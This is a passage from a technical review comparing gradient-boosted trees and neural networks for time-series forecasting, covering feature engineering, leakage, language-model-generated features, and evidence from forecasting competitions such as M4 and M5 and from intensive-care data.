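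Boosted trees usually need lags as well. *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England* (2026) removed groups of columns from four models and found that past demand was the most important group in all of them, although weather and calendar columns alone were a strong baseline. Extra columns can also reduce accuracy. In one model without demand lags, removing the COVID-19 columns cut test error by about 6%, because the link between the pandemic and demand had changed by the test period.

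A price of $1.50 means little when some items in a table cost 50 cents and others $50. Dividing each price by the item's usual price lets a tree find discounts on all of them with a single threshold. Average importance scores can hide the effect of price. In *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025), price columns mattered little overall but strongly changed some individual forecasts. A lower price raised predicted demand, but a price well below the average for similar products could reduce it, perhaps because buyers of premium cars see a low price as a sign of lower quality.

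A tree predicts from one row at a time, so it can use what other items sold last week only if a column records it, as a group average does. Item B's history is mostly zeros, but if 50 similar items rise and fall together and their daily noise is independent, the noise variance of their average is a fiftieth of a single item's.

A column that counts the days since the last event replaces a long chain of splits. To tell from lags alone that the last sale was ten days ago, a tree has to check that the first nine lags are zero and the tenth is not. With the column, it needs one or two splits.

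### Feature libraries and random filters

Software can produce such columns by the hundred. The Python library tsfresh computes just under 800 summaries of a series, according to *Bake off redux* (2023), a review of methods for classifying time series. Its selection step, which *Distributed and parallel time series feature extraction for industrial big data applications* (2016) introduced, tests each column separately for a link with the target. It then sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and keeps the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which

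$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k\,q}{m\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m\right)}$$

This keeps the expected share of useless columns in the selection at or below $q$. Without a correction, testing 7,831 useless columns at the 5% level would produce about 390 false discoveries. With $q=5\%$, if only one column passes, its p-value must be below about 7 in 10 million.

Like greedy training, testing columns one at a time misses columns that matter only together. In the XOR example, the last move and the trading column both fail the test. Selection may not help. In the comparison that *Bake off redux* reports, the best pipeline kept every tsfresh column and passed them to a Rotation Forest, whose trees split on mixtures of columns instead of single ones.

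The catch22 set is much smaller. *The Canonical Interval Forest (CIF) Classifier for Time Series Classification* (2020) reports that catch22's developers started with 7,658 features from an older toolbox and removed 766 that depend on a series' mean or variance. They also dropped features that failed to compute on many data sets, which left 4,791. They chose 22 of these, which *An Empirical Evaluation of Time-Series Feature Sets* (2021) describes as accurate across 93 classification tasks and not redundant with one another.

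That choice suits classification better than forecasting. An item that sells 4 units a day and one that sells 400 have identical catch22 values if their patterns match, but a forecaster needs the level most of all. *Feature Engineering Methods on Multivariate Time-Series Data for Financial Data Science Competitions* (2023) notes this omission and also computes the mean, variance and other basic statistics.

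ROCKET is closer to what a neural network does. It slides short filters along the series, as a convolutional layer does, but draws their weights at random and never trains them. *MINIROCKET* (2020) describes ROCKET as using 10,000 filters, each with a random length, weights, constant and spacing between the values it reads. Each filter produces two columns, its largest output and the share of its outputs that are positive. For item A's first week, a filter that subtracts each day's sales from the next day's gives −1, 2, −1, 4, 2 and −2, so its two columns hold 4, the largest daily rise, and 0.5, the share of days on which sales rose. With a spacing of seven, the same filter compares each day with the same weekday a week earlier.

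*ROCKET* (2019) matched the best classifiers of its time by feeding these 20,000 columns to a linear model. Its filters count as engineered features here because they are fixed before training, so getting good variables from raw history does not always require learned weights. Boosted trees may benefit less than a linear model does. Each random filter captures a useful pattern only roughly, and the accuracy comes from adding up thousands of weak columns, a sum that axis-aligned splits approximate poorly. The evidence for ROCKET also comes from classification, where the label describes the whole series, not from forecasting.

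### Language models as feature writers

A library applies the same formulas to every data set, whereas a language model can use the names of the columns. Murray, Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *ELATE*, had GPT-4o write Python code for new columns from a description of the data and the scores of earlier attempts. Their system ran ten rounds of this, pruned the weakest columns after each one, and gave the best 50 to XGBoost with fixed settings. They tested it on seven forecasting tasks against the original columns and against VEST, a package that computes summaries of the target's lags. The table shows the change in root mean squared error relative to the original columns:

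| Task | VEST | ELATE |
|---|---|---|
| Energy demand | −16% | −19% |
| Store sales | −9% | −12% |
| Transformer temperature | −5% | −8% |
| Air pollution | −4% | −6% |
| Meal orders | +3% | −5% |
| Influenza cases | +31% | −10% |
| Stock returns | 0% | 0% |

ELATE reduced the error by 8.4% on average, but the comparison overstates its benefit. The original columns included only the latest value of the target, so the gains from both ELATE and VEST include the benefit of adding averages that any analyst would add. On four tasks ELATE gained only two to three percentage points more than VEST, which is less than the margin of error on the scores. Its clearest advantage was on influenza, where the table has 965 rows and VEST's columns made XGBoost worse, but ELATE overfitted the validation data even on that task. A tsfresh run exceeded 128 GB of memory on six of the seven tasks, while ELATE took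 about three hours and $8 of model calls per task.

The language model's descriptions of its columns can be wrong even when the columns help. For store sales, it wrote a "momentum" column based on the mean minus the minimum of the last four weeks. Murray and colleagues interpret this column as showing whether sales are rising or falling, but it measures spread, because sales of 10, 12, 14 and 16 give the same value as 16, 14, 12 and 10.

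Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *When Do Corrective Features Help?* They left pretrained forecasters unchanged and trained boosted trees to correct their errors. The trees used columns from tsfresh, two earlier systems based on language models, an automated search over combinations of the input columns, and the paper's own system, in which GPT-5.2 proposes named features alongside that search. Candidates from every source had to correlate with the error that the trees still left on validation data, and could not nearly duplicate a column already accepted. The comparison covered six data sets and six forecasters.

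Their system reduced the error by 6% to 27% on average, depending on the forecaster, and outperformed each of the three outside systems overall. The clearest difference was on German electricity prices, where the language model proposed a column for renewable generation divided by total load, which tracks how wind and solar power push prices down. The search over about 600,000 possible combinations added little on its own.

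These percentages reflect access to covariates as well as the value of the engineered features, because Wang and colleagues gave covariates only to the trees and not to the forecasters. On the retail data, trees with the plain covariates already captured much of the gain. On M5's weekly sales, where the forecasters left little pattern in their errors, no source of features helped reliably. Features that the language model wrote as code, rather than as simple named combinations, rarely passed the test.

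### Columns that contain the future

Any engineered column can introduce leakage. *4Cast Lab* (2026), which describes a forecasting application, defines leakage as the use in training of information that would not yet exist at the time of the forecast. The simplest case is a rolling mean that includes the day being predicted. For item A on day 8, the mean of the seven previous days is 6.0. If the window ends on day 8 instead, the mean is 7.0, and a model that also has the six preceding lags, which sum to 38, can recover the target as 7 × 7.0 − 38 = 11.

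The safe procedure is to shift the series before computing the rolling statistics, as *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* does. Its lags also depend on which prices are complete when the forecast is due. They start at one day for two of the markets but at two days for the real-time market, where the previous day's prices are still incomplete.

Lags shorter than the forecast horizon are a common source of leakage. *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?* (2026) describes this problem in a baseline that repeats the value from 24 hours earlier. For a 336-hour forecast, the correct version repeats the last known day 14 times. The leaky version looks back 24 hours from each forecast hour, so 93% of its outputs are copies of actual future values. On one data set, the leak made the baseline's squared error appear 15% lower than that of trained networks,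 when it was actually 6% higher. The researchers noticed the leak when validation kept choosing a lag of 2 on every smooth series.

Leaks can also enter before anyone computes a feature. Hossain and Gani (2026), in *Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends*, predicted from satellite data whether meltwater lakes in Greenland would drain, refreeze or disappear under snow. They identify three routine steps that let later days influence earlier ones:

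- filling a gap by interpolating between the readings on either side;
- smoothing with a window centered on the day;
- attaching a whole-season statistic to every day of the season.

Replacing all three steps with versions that use only past days lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points. The original steps are harmless for describing a finished season.

The split between training and test data can also cause leakage. Randomly assigning a series' overlapping windows to folds puts values that test windows are meant to predict into training windows. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) found that this lowered a recurrent network's apparent error by 4.8%, from 1.731 to 1.648, with three-step windows and ten folds. Filling gaps, removing outliers and selecting columns must also be repeated within each fold. The *4Cast Lab* developers found that version 6.0 of their application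 had not done this.

Automatic feature construction increases the risk of leakage because nobody writes the code by hand. ELATE's prompt forbids negative shifts, which read later rows, discourages filling gaps from later values, and limits aggregates to earlier rows. Neural forecasters that take only raw windows need fewer of these rules, but a pretrained one may have been trained on the test series. Shchur and colleagues conclude that a public benchmark has to rely on developers to disclose this.

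### Boosted trees against the networks of 2016 to 2020

Trees can match a wide range of neural forecasters when they have good input features and no data leakage. In the best-known test of this, Elsayed and colleagues compared one XGBoost set-up on nine data sets with eight forecasting models from leading conferences. Seven of the eight were neural networks, and the other was a linear matrix factorization called TRMF.

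Each row of the input table held a window of recent target values, followed by the covariates of only the last time step. Including the covariates of the whole window made almost no difference on three of four data sets. On the fourth, a stock index with 81 covariates, it increased the error by 23%, from 0.078 to 0.096.

Four data sets had no covariates beyond the time stamp. The table gives WAPE for forecasts of the next 24 steps, or 9 for highway traffic:

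| Data set | Trees, lags only | Best other model, no calendar | Trees, lags and calendar | DeepGlo, with calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.099 | 0.095 (TRMF) | 0.089 | 0.094 |
| Hourly traffic | 0.568 | 0.102 (LSTNet) | 0.112 | 0.239 |
| Highway traffic, 5-minute | 0.051 | 0.057 (TRMF) | 0.048 | 0.070 |
| Exchange rates | 0.013 | 0.015 (TRMF) | 0.013 | 0.038 |

The benefit of engineered features is clearest on hourly traffic data. Trees given only 24 lags were much less accurate than LSTNet, a neural network that combines convolutional and recurrent layers. Adding calendar features cut the trees' error by four fifths. These features give the trees the day of the week and the hour being forecast, which they would otherwise have to infer from the shape of the 24-hour window.

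However, LSTNet's WAPE of 0.102 is doubtful. WAPE and mean absolute error should rise and fall together on the same test data, as they do for every other model. But LSTNet's mean absolute error was 0.014, twice that of DARNN, an attention-based network with a higher WAPE of 0.132. The trees with calendar columns had the lowest mean absolute error on this data set, at 0.006.

Other results need similar care. LSTNet's WAPE of 0.997 on electricity is about what a forecast of zero would score, which suggests that the rerun failed. In its original setting, LSTNet came close to the trees on solar power, with a relative error of 0.464 against their 0.455. On the stock index, the trees' absolute error was 70% lower than DARNN's, but their percentage error was six times as high. These results cannot both be true on the same scale, so the two models were probably scored in different units.

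The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) was the only network that consistently beat the trees. On a larger version of the electricity data, its WAPE was 0.055 and the trees' was 0.067, which is 22% higher. On a larger version of the traffic data, its WAPE was 0.095 and the trees' was 0.148, which is 56% higher. Both models had calendar columns, but TFT used a longer history than the trees' short window of lags. The gap may therefore reflect unequal inputs as well as learned features.

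All of these networks date from 2020 or earlier, before PatchTST and the pretrained forecasters. Later comparisons are mixed. On *fev-bench*, as described earlier, the result for CatBoost and TFT depended on the measure. *FETS Benchmark* (2026) reviews energy forecasting and finds that tuned trees remain highly competitive with networks trained for the same task and need much less tuning. One exception it cites used a long history, six years of hourly Belgian electricity prices, on which a deep feed-forward network had a percentage error of 12.3%, compared with 13.7% to 13.9% for boosted trees. Manoj (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Load Forecasting for a Single Household*, also found TFT more accurate than LightGBM and XGBoost with lag and calendar columns, but the data came from one British home.

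### Seven summaries in intensive care

*Which Model, For Which Variable?* (Fracarolli and Riezler, November 2026) tests trees against stronger competitors, with far less data per series. It forecasts 94 variables, including vital signs, laboratory values and drug doses, for intensive-care patients over the next 24 hours. In its five hospital databases, only 9% to 19% of the hourly cells contain a reading. The original 14 models included PatchTST, recurrent networks, a transformer designed for irregular clinical data and two pretrained forecasters.

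They then added LightGBM, with one model per variable and seven summaries of that variable's last 24 hours: the last value, mean, minimum, maximum, number of readings, hours since the last reading, and last value minus first. Fixed patient characteristics and the number of hours ahead completed the table. They used the same settings on every database, whereas they tuned the networks separately for each one. The errors below are mean squared errors on variables scaled to a standard deviation of 1, averaged over variables with at least 100 readings:

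| Database | Training stays | LightGBM | Best network | LightGBM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMM | 2,900 | 0.530 | 0.577 | 8.1% |
| HiRID | 5,500 | 0.450 | 0.487 | 7.6% |
| MIMIC-III | 18,000 | 0.420 | 0.444 | 5.4% |
| MIMIC-IV | 30,000 | 0.436 | 0.443 | 1.6% |
| eICU | 50,000 | 0.411 | 0.418 | 1.7% |

LightGBM had the lowest error of any single model on all five databases. Its lead was much smaller on the two largest, which would make sense if networks need many examples to learn variables that the seven summaries provide directly. Five databases are too few to establish this explanation, and they also differ in their patients and in how often staff take readings. Fracarolli and Riezler report this comparison separately from their main results because they added LightGBM after they had already used the test data once.

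The trees did especially well on laboratory values and rarely recorded variables. Fracarolli and Riezler suggest that one reason is that the trees were given the hours since the last reading. For a daily blood test, a value from two hours ago means something very different from one from 22 hours ago. The networks weren't given this number directly, though they could in principle have worked it out from markers showing which hours had a reading.

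On medication, LightGBM trailed the best network by 2.4% to 9.6%. Drug doses change in steps as staff start, reduce and stop infusions. On the two smallest databases, the best model for medication was DLinear, which has no hidden layers but takes the whole sequence of hours as input. The trees' summaries may therefore have been more of a weakness there than any lack of learned variables.

### What fixed columns leave out

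Any summary discards something. Suppose two patients receive a drug at these hourly rates:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Patient 2 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The two patients have the same values for all seven summaries, including a last value of 2, a mean of 4.5, a minimum of 2 and a maximum of 8. But staff only lowered the first patient's dose, in two steps, while they lowered the second patient's and then raised it back to the full rate. That difference could well affect what happens next, and no tree can separate the two patients using these columns. A tree could separate them if someone thought to add a column for the number of dose increases.

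Adding raw lags is an obvious remedy because they preserve the full sequence, but it brings back the problems described earlier, especially for shapes that can occur at any position or that stretch and shrink in time. Random filters such as ROCKET's detect a pattern at any position, but the two summary columns from each filter do not record where the pattern occurred, and a forecaster often needs to know whether a spike came yesterday or three weeks ago.

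The harder limit is that a person or program must propose each feature. A feature library covers only the patterns its developers had in mind. A language model can add quantities that people in a field have already named, such as the share of renewable power, but it needs meaningful column names to do so. Murray and colleagues had to leave out some standard forecasting benchmarks because the columns in those datasets had no descriptions. A network trained on the raw data needs neither proposed features nor meaningful column names, but it does need enough data to find the pattern.

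Fracarolli and Riezler provide a rough measure of what the seven summaries miss. They combined LightGBM's forecasts with those of the networks and simpler models, using separate weights for each variable. The combination's error was 2.9% to 5.9% lower than LightGBM's alone, and the difference was statistically significant on four of the five databases. Averaging alone would account for some of that gain, since combining four copies of the same network, trained from different random starts, reduced the error by 1% to 8% compared with the best copy. The gain from patterns only the networks found is therefore probably smaller than 2.9% to 5.9%.

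## What forecasting competitions show

In most of the comparisons so far, the same researchers built both the trees and the networks, and they may have been better at building one than the other. In a forecasting contest, entrants build whatever they think will win, and the organizers score the forecasts on data that no entrant has seen. A contest therefore shows what each kind of model can do when skilled people build it, but its ranking also reflects everything else the entrants did, from cleaning the data to averaging dozens of models.

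### M4, a contest without covariates

The M4 competition of 2018 supplied 100,000 series, most of them yearly, quarterly or monthly. Entrants received the numbers and a label for the field each series came from, such as finance. Without dates, they could not build month or weekday columns, and they had no data on prices or promotions. A tree could use only lags and quantities computed from them, and many series had strong trends, which trees with constant leaves cannot extrapolate. All six entries that relied on machine learning alone did worse than a combination of three simple statistical methods, according to *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020), by the software company SAS.

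The winner was a hybrid, which Smyl (2020) describes in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*. For a series with one seasonal cycle, it first tracks the level $l_t$ by exponential smoothing:

$$l_t=\alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t}+(1-\alpha)\,l_{t-1}$$

Here $s_t$ is the seasonal factor for that time of year, such as 1.3 for December sales. The method divides recent values by the latest level and by their seasonal factors, takes logarithms, and passes the result $x$ to a recurrent network that many series share. The forecast multiplies the level and the seasonal factor back in:

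$$\hat y_{t+h}=e^{\text{NN}(x)_h}\;l_t\;s_{t+h}$$

Training fits $\alpha$ and the first seasonal factors for each series together with the network's weights. A person designed part of this representation, and the network learned the rest. Smyl writes that accuracy would have dropped without a recurrent state, but gives no figures. According to *The M4 Competition*, the organizers' account of the results, the hybrid was close to 10% more accurate than the combination benchmark.

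The M4 runner-up, *FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2020), computed features of each series and trained XGBoost to turn them into weights for averaging other methods' forecasts. Seven of those methods were statistical, and they supplied the trends. The trees only chose the weights, so the limit on their leaf values did no harm. Makridakis and colleagues later noted that the winner and runner-up were about as accurate as the median of four statistical forecasts, so M4 is modest evidence for either kind of model.

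### Six contests on Kaggle

Contests on the website Kaggle gave entrants more to work with. Bojer and Meldgaard (2021), in *Kaggle forecasting competitions*, reviewed six of them:

| Contest | Series | Covariates that helped | Winning entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart store sales, 2014 | 3,331 | Holidays | Statistical smoothing |
| Walmart stormy weather, 2015 | 255 | Few | Smooth curves and linear regression |
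| Rossmann drugstores, 2015 | 1,115 | Promotions, holidays | XGBoost |
| Wikipedia page views, 2017 | 145,000 | None | Recurrent networks |
| Favorita groceries, 2018 | 210,000 | Promotions, holidays | LightGBM and neural networks |
| Recruit restaurants, 2018 | 821 | Reservations, holidays | LightGBM, XGBoost and neural networks |

Simple rules that repeat past values had errors 35% to 290% larger than the winners'. XGBoost did not exist during the first contest and was new during the second, so the results of those two contests provide little evidence about trees.

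Neural networks took six of the top eight places in the Wikipedia contest, which had very many series and no useful covariates. In the restaurant contest, which had few series and informative booking data, recurrent and convolutional networks finished 21st, 23rd and 25th, about 2% behind the winner. Bojer and Meldgaard suggest that the strength of boosted trees is modeling external information. The size of the data set could also explain the pattern, and six contests are too few to separate the two explanations.

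Some of the winning networks used hand-built variables as well as learned ones. The Wikipedia winner found that a recurrent network has trouble remembering a yearly cycle, and added page views from a quarter, half a year and a year earlier as inputs. One of the networks in the winning Favorita entry used much the same rolling statistics as LightGBM. The Wikipedia entries in fourth and sixth place, however, did well with little feature engineering.

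The winning Rossmann entry corrected XGBoost's forecasts with a linear trend model because trees cannot extrapolate. The rest of the entry was mostly input features: moving averages by product and promotion status, and counters for the days until, into and after each holiday or promotion. The third-placed entry was a neural network that did not take past sales as input. It learned an embedding, a short vector of numbers, for each store and each other category, and combined these with promotion and calendar data.

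### M5 and its winners

The M5 contest of 2020 resembled the Favorita contest. Entrants received Walmart sales history, weekly prices, special events and the days on which each state allowed purchases with food assistance. They forecast 30,490 series, one for each item in each store, and the organizers summed these forecasts to score the higher levels of aggregation. Of 5,507 teams, only 415 beat the best benchmark, which was exponential smoothing fitted to each series.

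The winner, a South Korean undergraduate, fitted a recursive and a direct LightGBM model to each of the store, category and department groups described earlier, for a total of 220 models. The forecast for each series was the plain average of the six models that covered it. *Simple averaging of direct and recursive forecasts via partial pooling* (In and Jung, 2022) calls this grouping partial pooling because each model learns from many series but not all of them. The models used ordinary inputs: item and store labels, calendar, events, promotions, prices and past sales. The winner chose the final design by comparing the average and spread of errors over the last four 28-day periods.

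The runner-up combined LightGBM, a tree-based model, with N-BEATS, a neural forecaster. LightGBM received only calendar and price columns, while N-BEATS received only past sales and forecast the top five levels of aggregation, such as total sales and sales by state. Multipliers then adjusted the LightGBM forecasts to follow the trend in the N-BEATS forecasts. The fifth-placed entry corrected the overall level of its tree forecasts more crudely, by scaling them to match each department's average sales over the previous 28 days.

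Third place went to 43 neural networks, with no trees. In *Robust recurrent network model for intermittent time-series forecasting*, Jeon and Seong (2022) started from DeepAR, a recurrent network that outputs a probability distribution for each day. DeepAR forecasts each day using its earlier forecasts as inputs, but its training inputs are normally real past sales. Jeon and Seong instead trained it on inputs sampled from its own forecasts, so that it learned to handle its errors. They also gave it about 100 engineered features similar to the winner's.

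The table shows the weighted errors (WRMSSE) at some of the twelve levels:

| Level | Winner (trees) | Second (trees and N-BEATS) | Third (networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 0.199 | 0.186 | 0.236 |
| Each store | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.421 |
| Each item, all stores | 0.966 | 1.023 | 0.950 |
| Each item in each store | 0.884 | 0.907 | 0.875 |
| Average of all 12 levels | 0.520 | 0.528 | 0.536 |

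The networks were more accurate than the winning trees on individual items but less accurate on totals. Errors in the same direction add up in a total, while independent errors largely cancel, so the networks' errors probably tended more in the same direction across items. When Makridakis and colleagues ranked the top 50 entries with every series counting equally, the networks came 6th, the winner 13th and the runner-up 47th.

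All the entries forecast single items poorly. The top 50 improved on exponential smoothing by an average of 40% for total sales but only 3% at the three lowest levels of aggregation. Croston's method, long a standard for items that sell rarely, had an error of 0.926 on items in single stores, compared with the winner's 0.884.

In a parallel track, entrants forecast nine quantiles of each series instead of one number. Boosted trees won that track too. Lainder and Wolfinger (2022), in *Forecasting with gradient boosted trees*, credit their win to data augmentation, careful tuning and cross-validation. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023) describes the third-placed entry, which combined boosted trees with neural networks.

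### Why so many entrants succeeded with trees

Januschowski, Wang and colleagues (2021) expected neural networks to do better in M5 than they did. They worked at Amazon, and two of them had helped develop DeepAR. In *Forecasting with trees*, they attribute the result mostly to software and time.

LightGBM's default settings work well on new data. One entrant used LightGBM with minimal feature engineering and placed 59th, in the top 1.1% of teams. A good result therefore did not require elaborate features, although the winner improved on the benchmark by 22%, compared with 14% for the 50th-place entry.

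LightGBM also has a built-in loss that suits sparse sales. The Tweedie distribution allows many exact zeros and a long tail of large values. Its loss for actual sales $y$ and a forecast $\mu$ is

$$L(y,\mu)=\frac{\mu^{2-p}}{2-p}-\frac{y\,\mu^{1-p}}{1-p},\qquad 1<p<2$$

The slope of this loss with respect to the forecast is $(\mu-y)/\mu^p$, whereas the slope of squared error is proportional to $\mu-y$. Both losses are smallest when the forecast equals the average, which also minimizes M5's squared-error measure, but they weight rows differently. With $p=1.5$, missing by 5 units on a forecast of 100 has a thousandth of the influence of the same miss on a forecast of 1. As a result, the fastest sellers no longer dominate training in a table that pools items A and B with thousands of others. Neural forecasting packages did not offer this loss at the time, so Jeon and Seong had to write it themselves.

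The third reason is that trees are unaffected by the scale of their inputs, so they can use lags from slow and fast sellers without rescaling. Networks are sensitive to it, and scaling sparse series badly can ruin training. How well a design like DeepAR performs can therefore depend on who trains it. The M5 runner-up found that LightGBM consistently beat DeepAR on the lower levels, while Jeon and Seong's modified DeepAR beat the M5 winner on them.

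Entrants using tree-based models could spend their time on input columns, validation and averaging because the tree-building code needed little attention. None of the top M5 teams reported changing it, whereas Smyl had to write custom software to win M4. Entrants can also copy a useful column from a forum post in minutes, but moving a component from one neural network to another is often difficult.

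### What one setting was worth

Januschowski and colleagues ran two neural forecasters on M5's item-and-store series and compared them with the winner of the uncertainty track. MQCNN is a convolutional network that outputs quantiles directly. The table gives the quantile loss averaged over the nine levels, and the loss at two of them:

| Model | Average | 50% quantile | 99.5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
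| Uncertainty-track winner (boosted trees) | 0.336 | 0.698 | 0.055 |
| DeepAR, default settings | 0.440 | 0.766 | 0.310 |
| DeepAR, one setting changed | 0.347 | 0.705 | 0.074 |
| MQCNN, default settings | 0.351 | 0.712 | 0.084 |

By default, DeepAR assumes that sales follow a Student-t distribution, which is symmetric and allows negative and fractional sales. Replacing it with the negative binomial, which allows only whole numbers from zero up, was enough to close 89% of the gap to the winner. Most of the original gap came from the top three quantiles, where the shape of the assumed distribution matters most.

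DeepAR could learn the same kinds of internal variables in both runs, so a weak representation cannot explain why its default version did so badly. Someone comparing only the default version with the winning trees would have found a 31% deficit and might have blamed the architecture. The 3% gap that remained after the change could come from tuning, engineered columns or averaging as easily as from the model. The changed version also did better on these series than three of the other four top-five entries in the uncertainty track. However, Januschowski and colleagues ran it after the contest, when the test sales were public, so it did not face the same conditions as the entrants.

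These runs show that the choice of loss can matter far more than the choice between trees and networks, but they do not measure what a learned representation adds. The closest comparison in M5 is between the first-place trees and the third-place networks, which used similar columns and the same Tweedie loss. The trees were 3% better overall, and the networks were 1% better on items in single stores. However, the two entries also differed in how they pooled and averaged their models.

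Januschowski and colleagues add that random forests were once Amazon's preferred method for products with little sales history and that it took "intense research" to replace them with better neural models. They publish no figures for this, but a company can spend years developing a network, whereas M5 entrants had four months.

### Energy meters in buildings

In the ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III, a Kaggle competition held in late 2019, entrants made long-range forecasts of hourly energy use in about 1,440 buildings. Miller, Hao and Fu (2022) found in *Gradient boosting machines and careful pre-processing work best* that the best entries were mostly ensembles of boosted trees, with LightGBM the most popular library.

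They also surveyed entrants, mostly from the top 5%, about which steps had mattered. Over 70% rated data cleaning very or extremely important, and over 70% said the same of feature engineering. Building and tuning the models ranked lower. This agrees with the account by Januschowski and colleagues, but only 27 people answered, more than a year after the contest. Most respondents had also chosen trees, and someone whose model works well with default settings will naturally remember the data work as the hard part. The survey cannot show whether a network would have needed less data work.

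### Habits, luck and one retailer

The number of LightGBM entries near the top of M5 is weaker evidence of an accuracy advantage than it looks. The organizers learned the methods of only 17 of the top 50 teams and know almost nothing about the rest of the field. If nearly everyone used LightGBM, it would fill the top 50 even if it were no more accurate than other methods. Entrants had reason to use it because it had featured in the winning entries of the Favorita and restaurant contests, and M5's public discussions centered on it. A purely neural entry finished third, which is more impressive if few teams tried one, but the number that did is unknown.

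Luck also affects the rankings. M5 scored a single period of 28 days, and only 3% separated first place from fifth. Many teams misjudged their own models. Of the 672 teams that had at some point submitted forecasts that would have beaten the best benchmark, only 415 selected such a submission for final scoring. Bojer and Meldgaard consider the gaps between first and 25th place in three of the six Kaggle contests small enough to be due to chance.

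Nearly all the winners averaged several models, so the rankings compare ensembles. The Favorita and restaurant winners combined tree models with neural networks, and their final scores don't show how much each part contributed. Most of this evidence also comes from sales forecasting. M5 covers one American retailer, and its dollar weights favored entries that did well on expensive, fast-selling items. All of these contests ended by mid-2020, before PatchTST and the pretrained forecasters.

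### Store sales in Southeast Europe

A later comparison seems to favor trees much more strongly. Hobor, Brčić and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting*, used 46,841 daily series of hygiene products from 446 stores of one retailer. On average, items sold nothing on about two thirds of days. The researchers forecast 26 weeks of daily sales, summed them by week and measured the root mean squared error. The columns included lags, rolling statistics, promotions, and prices relative to competitors. In the last column of the table, a neural network had filled the gaps in the training data:

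| Model | One model per product group | One model for all groups | One model for all groups, gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 4.83 | 5.05 | 6.11 |
| LightGBM | 4.85 | 4.95 | 7.93 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 7.77 | 14.06 | 7.13 |
| N-HiTS | 12.76 | 13.74 | 7.79 |
| N-BEATS | 13.63 | 13.74 | 7.85 |

The trees and the networks did different tasks. The trees forecast each day using all the data up to the day before, while the networks forecast all 182 days at once. When the trees forecast the last day of week 20, they already had the first six days of that week's sales, which a retailer planning half a year ahead would not have.

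Hobor and colleagues say they checked this by giving the networks updated histories too, and that the networks did no better or did worse, but they give no figures. This is odd, because recent sales should help a model that has learned to use them. It suggests that the networks had not trained well. Forecasting the mean gave an error of 12.02, lower than the errors of N-HiTS and N-BEATS in the first column. In the second column, these two networks have identical scores on all eight of the paper's measures, so one set is probably a copying mistake. The researchers also used LightGBM to select the engineered features, which may have favored the trees.

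In the model for all groups, filling the gaps in the training data roughly halved the Temporal Fusion Transformer's error and raised LightGBM's by 60%, which put the network ahead. A fair test would make the trees forecast all 26 weeks from the same starting date. Iyer and Dabbeeru's comparison did this, and the two kinds of model were about equally accurate on familiar items.

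## Items and stores that were not in the training data

Retailers keep changing what they sell, so forecasting models regularly have to forecast items that were not in their training data. In Iyer and Dabbeeru's data from Dominick's, a Chicago grocery chain, 11% to 21% of the series in each product category had begun less than 26 weeks before the forecast, compared with under 2% in their data from three other retailers. A model's accuracy on new items depends largely on how it tells one item from another.

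### Labels, averages, embeddings and states

Suppose the shop also sells item C, at a steady 10 units a day and a price of $2.00, but the training table doesn't include it. The small tree described earlier tests the price and then whether the mean of the last 7 days is above 4. On the five training rows, the test "is this item A?" splits the full-price rows the same way, so training could have chosen either test. The test on the mean puts item C in item A's leaf, which gives a forecast of 5. The test on the label puts it in item B's leaf, because C is not A, and the forecast is 0.5.

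LightGBM can split on labels directly. According to *Advanced Topics* in the LightGBM documentation, the software converts labels to integer codes and aligns new data with the labels from training. Each split on the label lists the items that go to one branch and sends all others to the other branch. A new label is on no list, so it always goes with the unlisted items, regardless of their sales.

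Analysts often replace the label with a number, such as the item's average sales in the training rows, which is 8.7 for item A and 0.5 for item B. An item without training rows has no such average. H2O's Driverless AI software uses the average of the whole table for these items, according to its documentation page *Missing and Unseen Levels Handling*, so item C would get 5.4. If the column instead holds how often each label occurs, the software enters 0.

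Neural forecasters often learn an embedding for each item together with the network's other weights. The network takes this vector as an extra input:

$$z=\sigma(Wx+Ve_i+b)$$

Here $x$ holds the recent sales and covariates, and $e_i$ is the vector for item $i$. Item C has no trained vector, so an embedding has the same weakness as a label in a tree. Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2024), in *On the Regularization of Learnable Embeddings for Time Series Forecasting*, warn that embeddings can become mere identifiers that the shared layers depend on. They tested several remedies. Those that disturb the vectors during training, for example by periodically resetting them to random values, improved accuracy the most, both on the training series and after transferring the network to new ones.

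A network can also compute a description of the item from its recent sales, using weights that are the same for every item and so work for item C too. If the network divides sales by their recent average at the start and multiplies by it at the end, it only has to learn that an ordinary day's sales are close to the average, and its forecast for C is 10. Trees can use the same scaling. A rolling mean describes item C as well as it describes item A, and dividing the target by that mean would bring the forecast up to C's level.

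### Holding out a fifth of the items

Iyer and Dabbeeru's network uses such a description. They call it a world model, a term for models that predict how an environment responds to actions, which here are the retailer's planned prices and promotions. A transformer turns an item's recent sales, prices and calendar into a state $s_t$. A recurrent layer $f$ then moves the state forward one period at a time under the plan $p$:

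$$s_{t+h}=f(p_{t+h},\,s_{t+h-1}),\qquad \hat y_{t+h}=\ell\,e^{\,b_{t+h}+g_{t+h}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the item's recent average sales. The network uses the state to compute the ordinary demand, $b$, and the lift from the plan, $g$, which is exactly zero when the retailer plans nothing. It takes item and store labels as input only in this last step.

The nine data sets cover M5, six Dominick's categories, breakfast items from *Breakfast at the Frat*, and the Ecuadorian grocer Corporación Favorita. Forecasts run 8 weeks ahead on weekly data and 28 days ahead on daily data. Iyer and Dabbeeru tuned both models one setting at a time, keeping a change only if the average over three random seeds improved by more than the usual variation between seeds.

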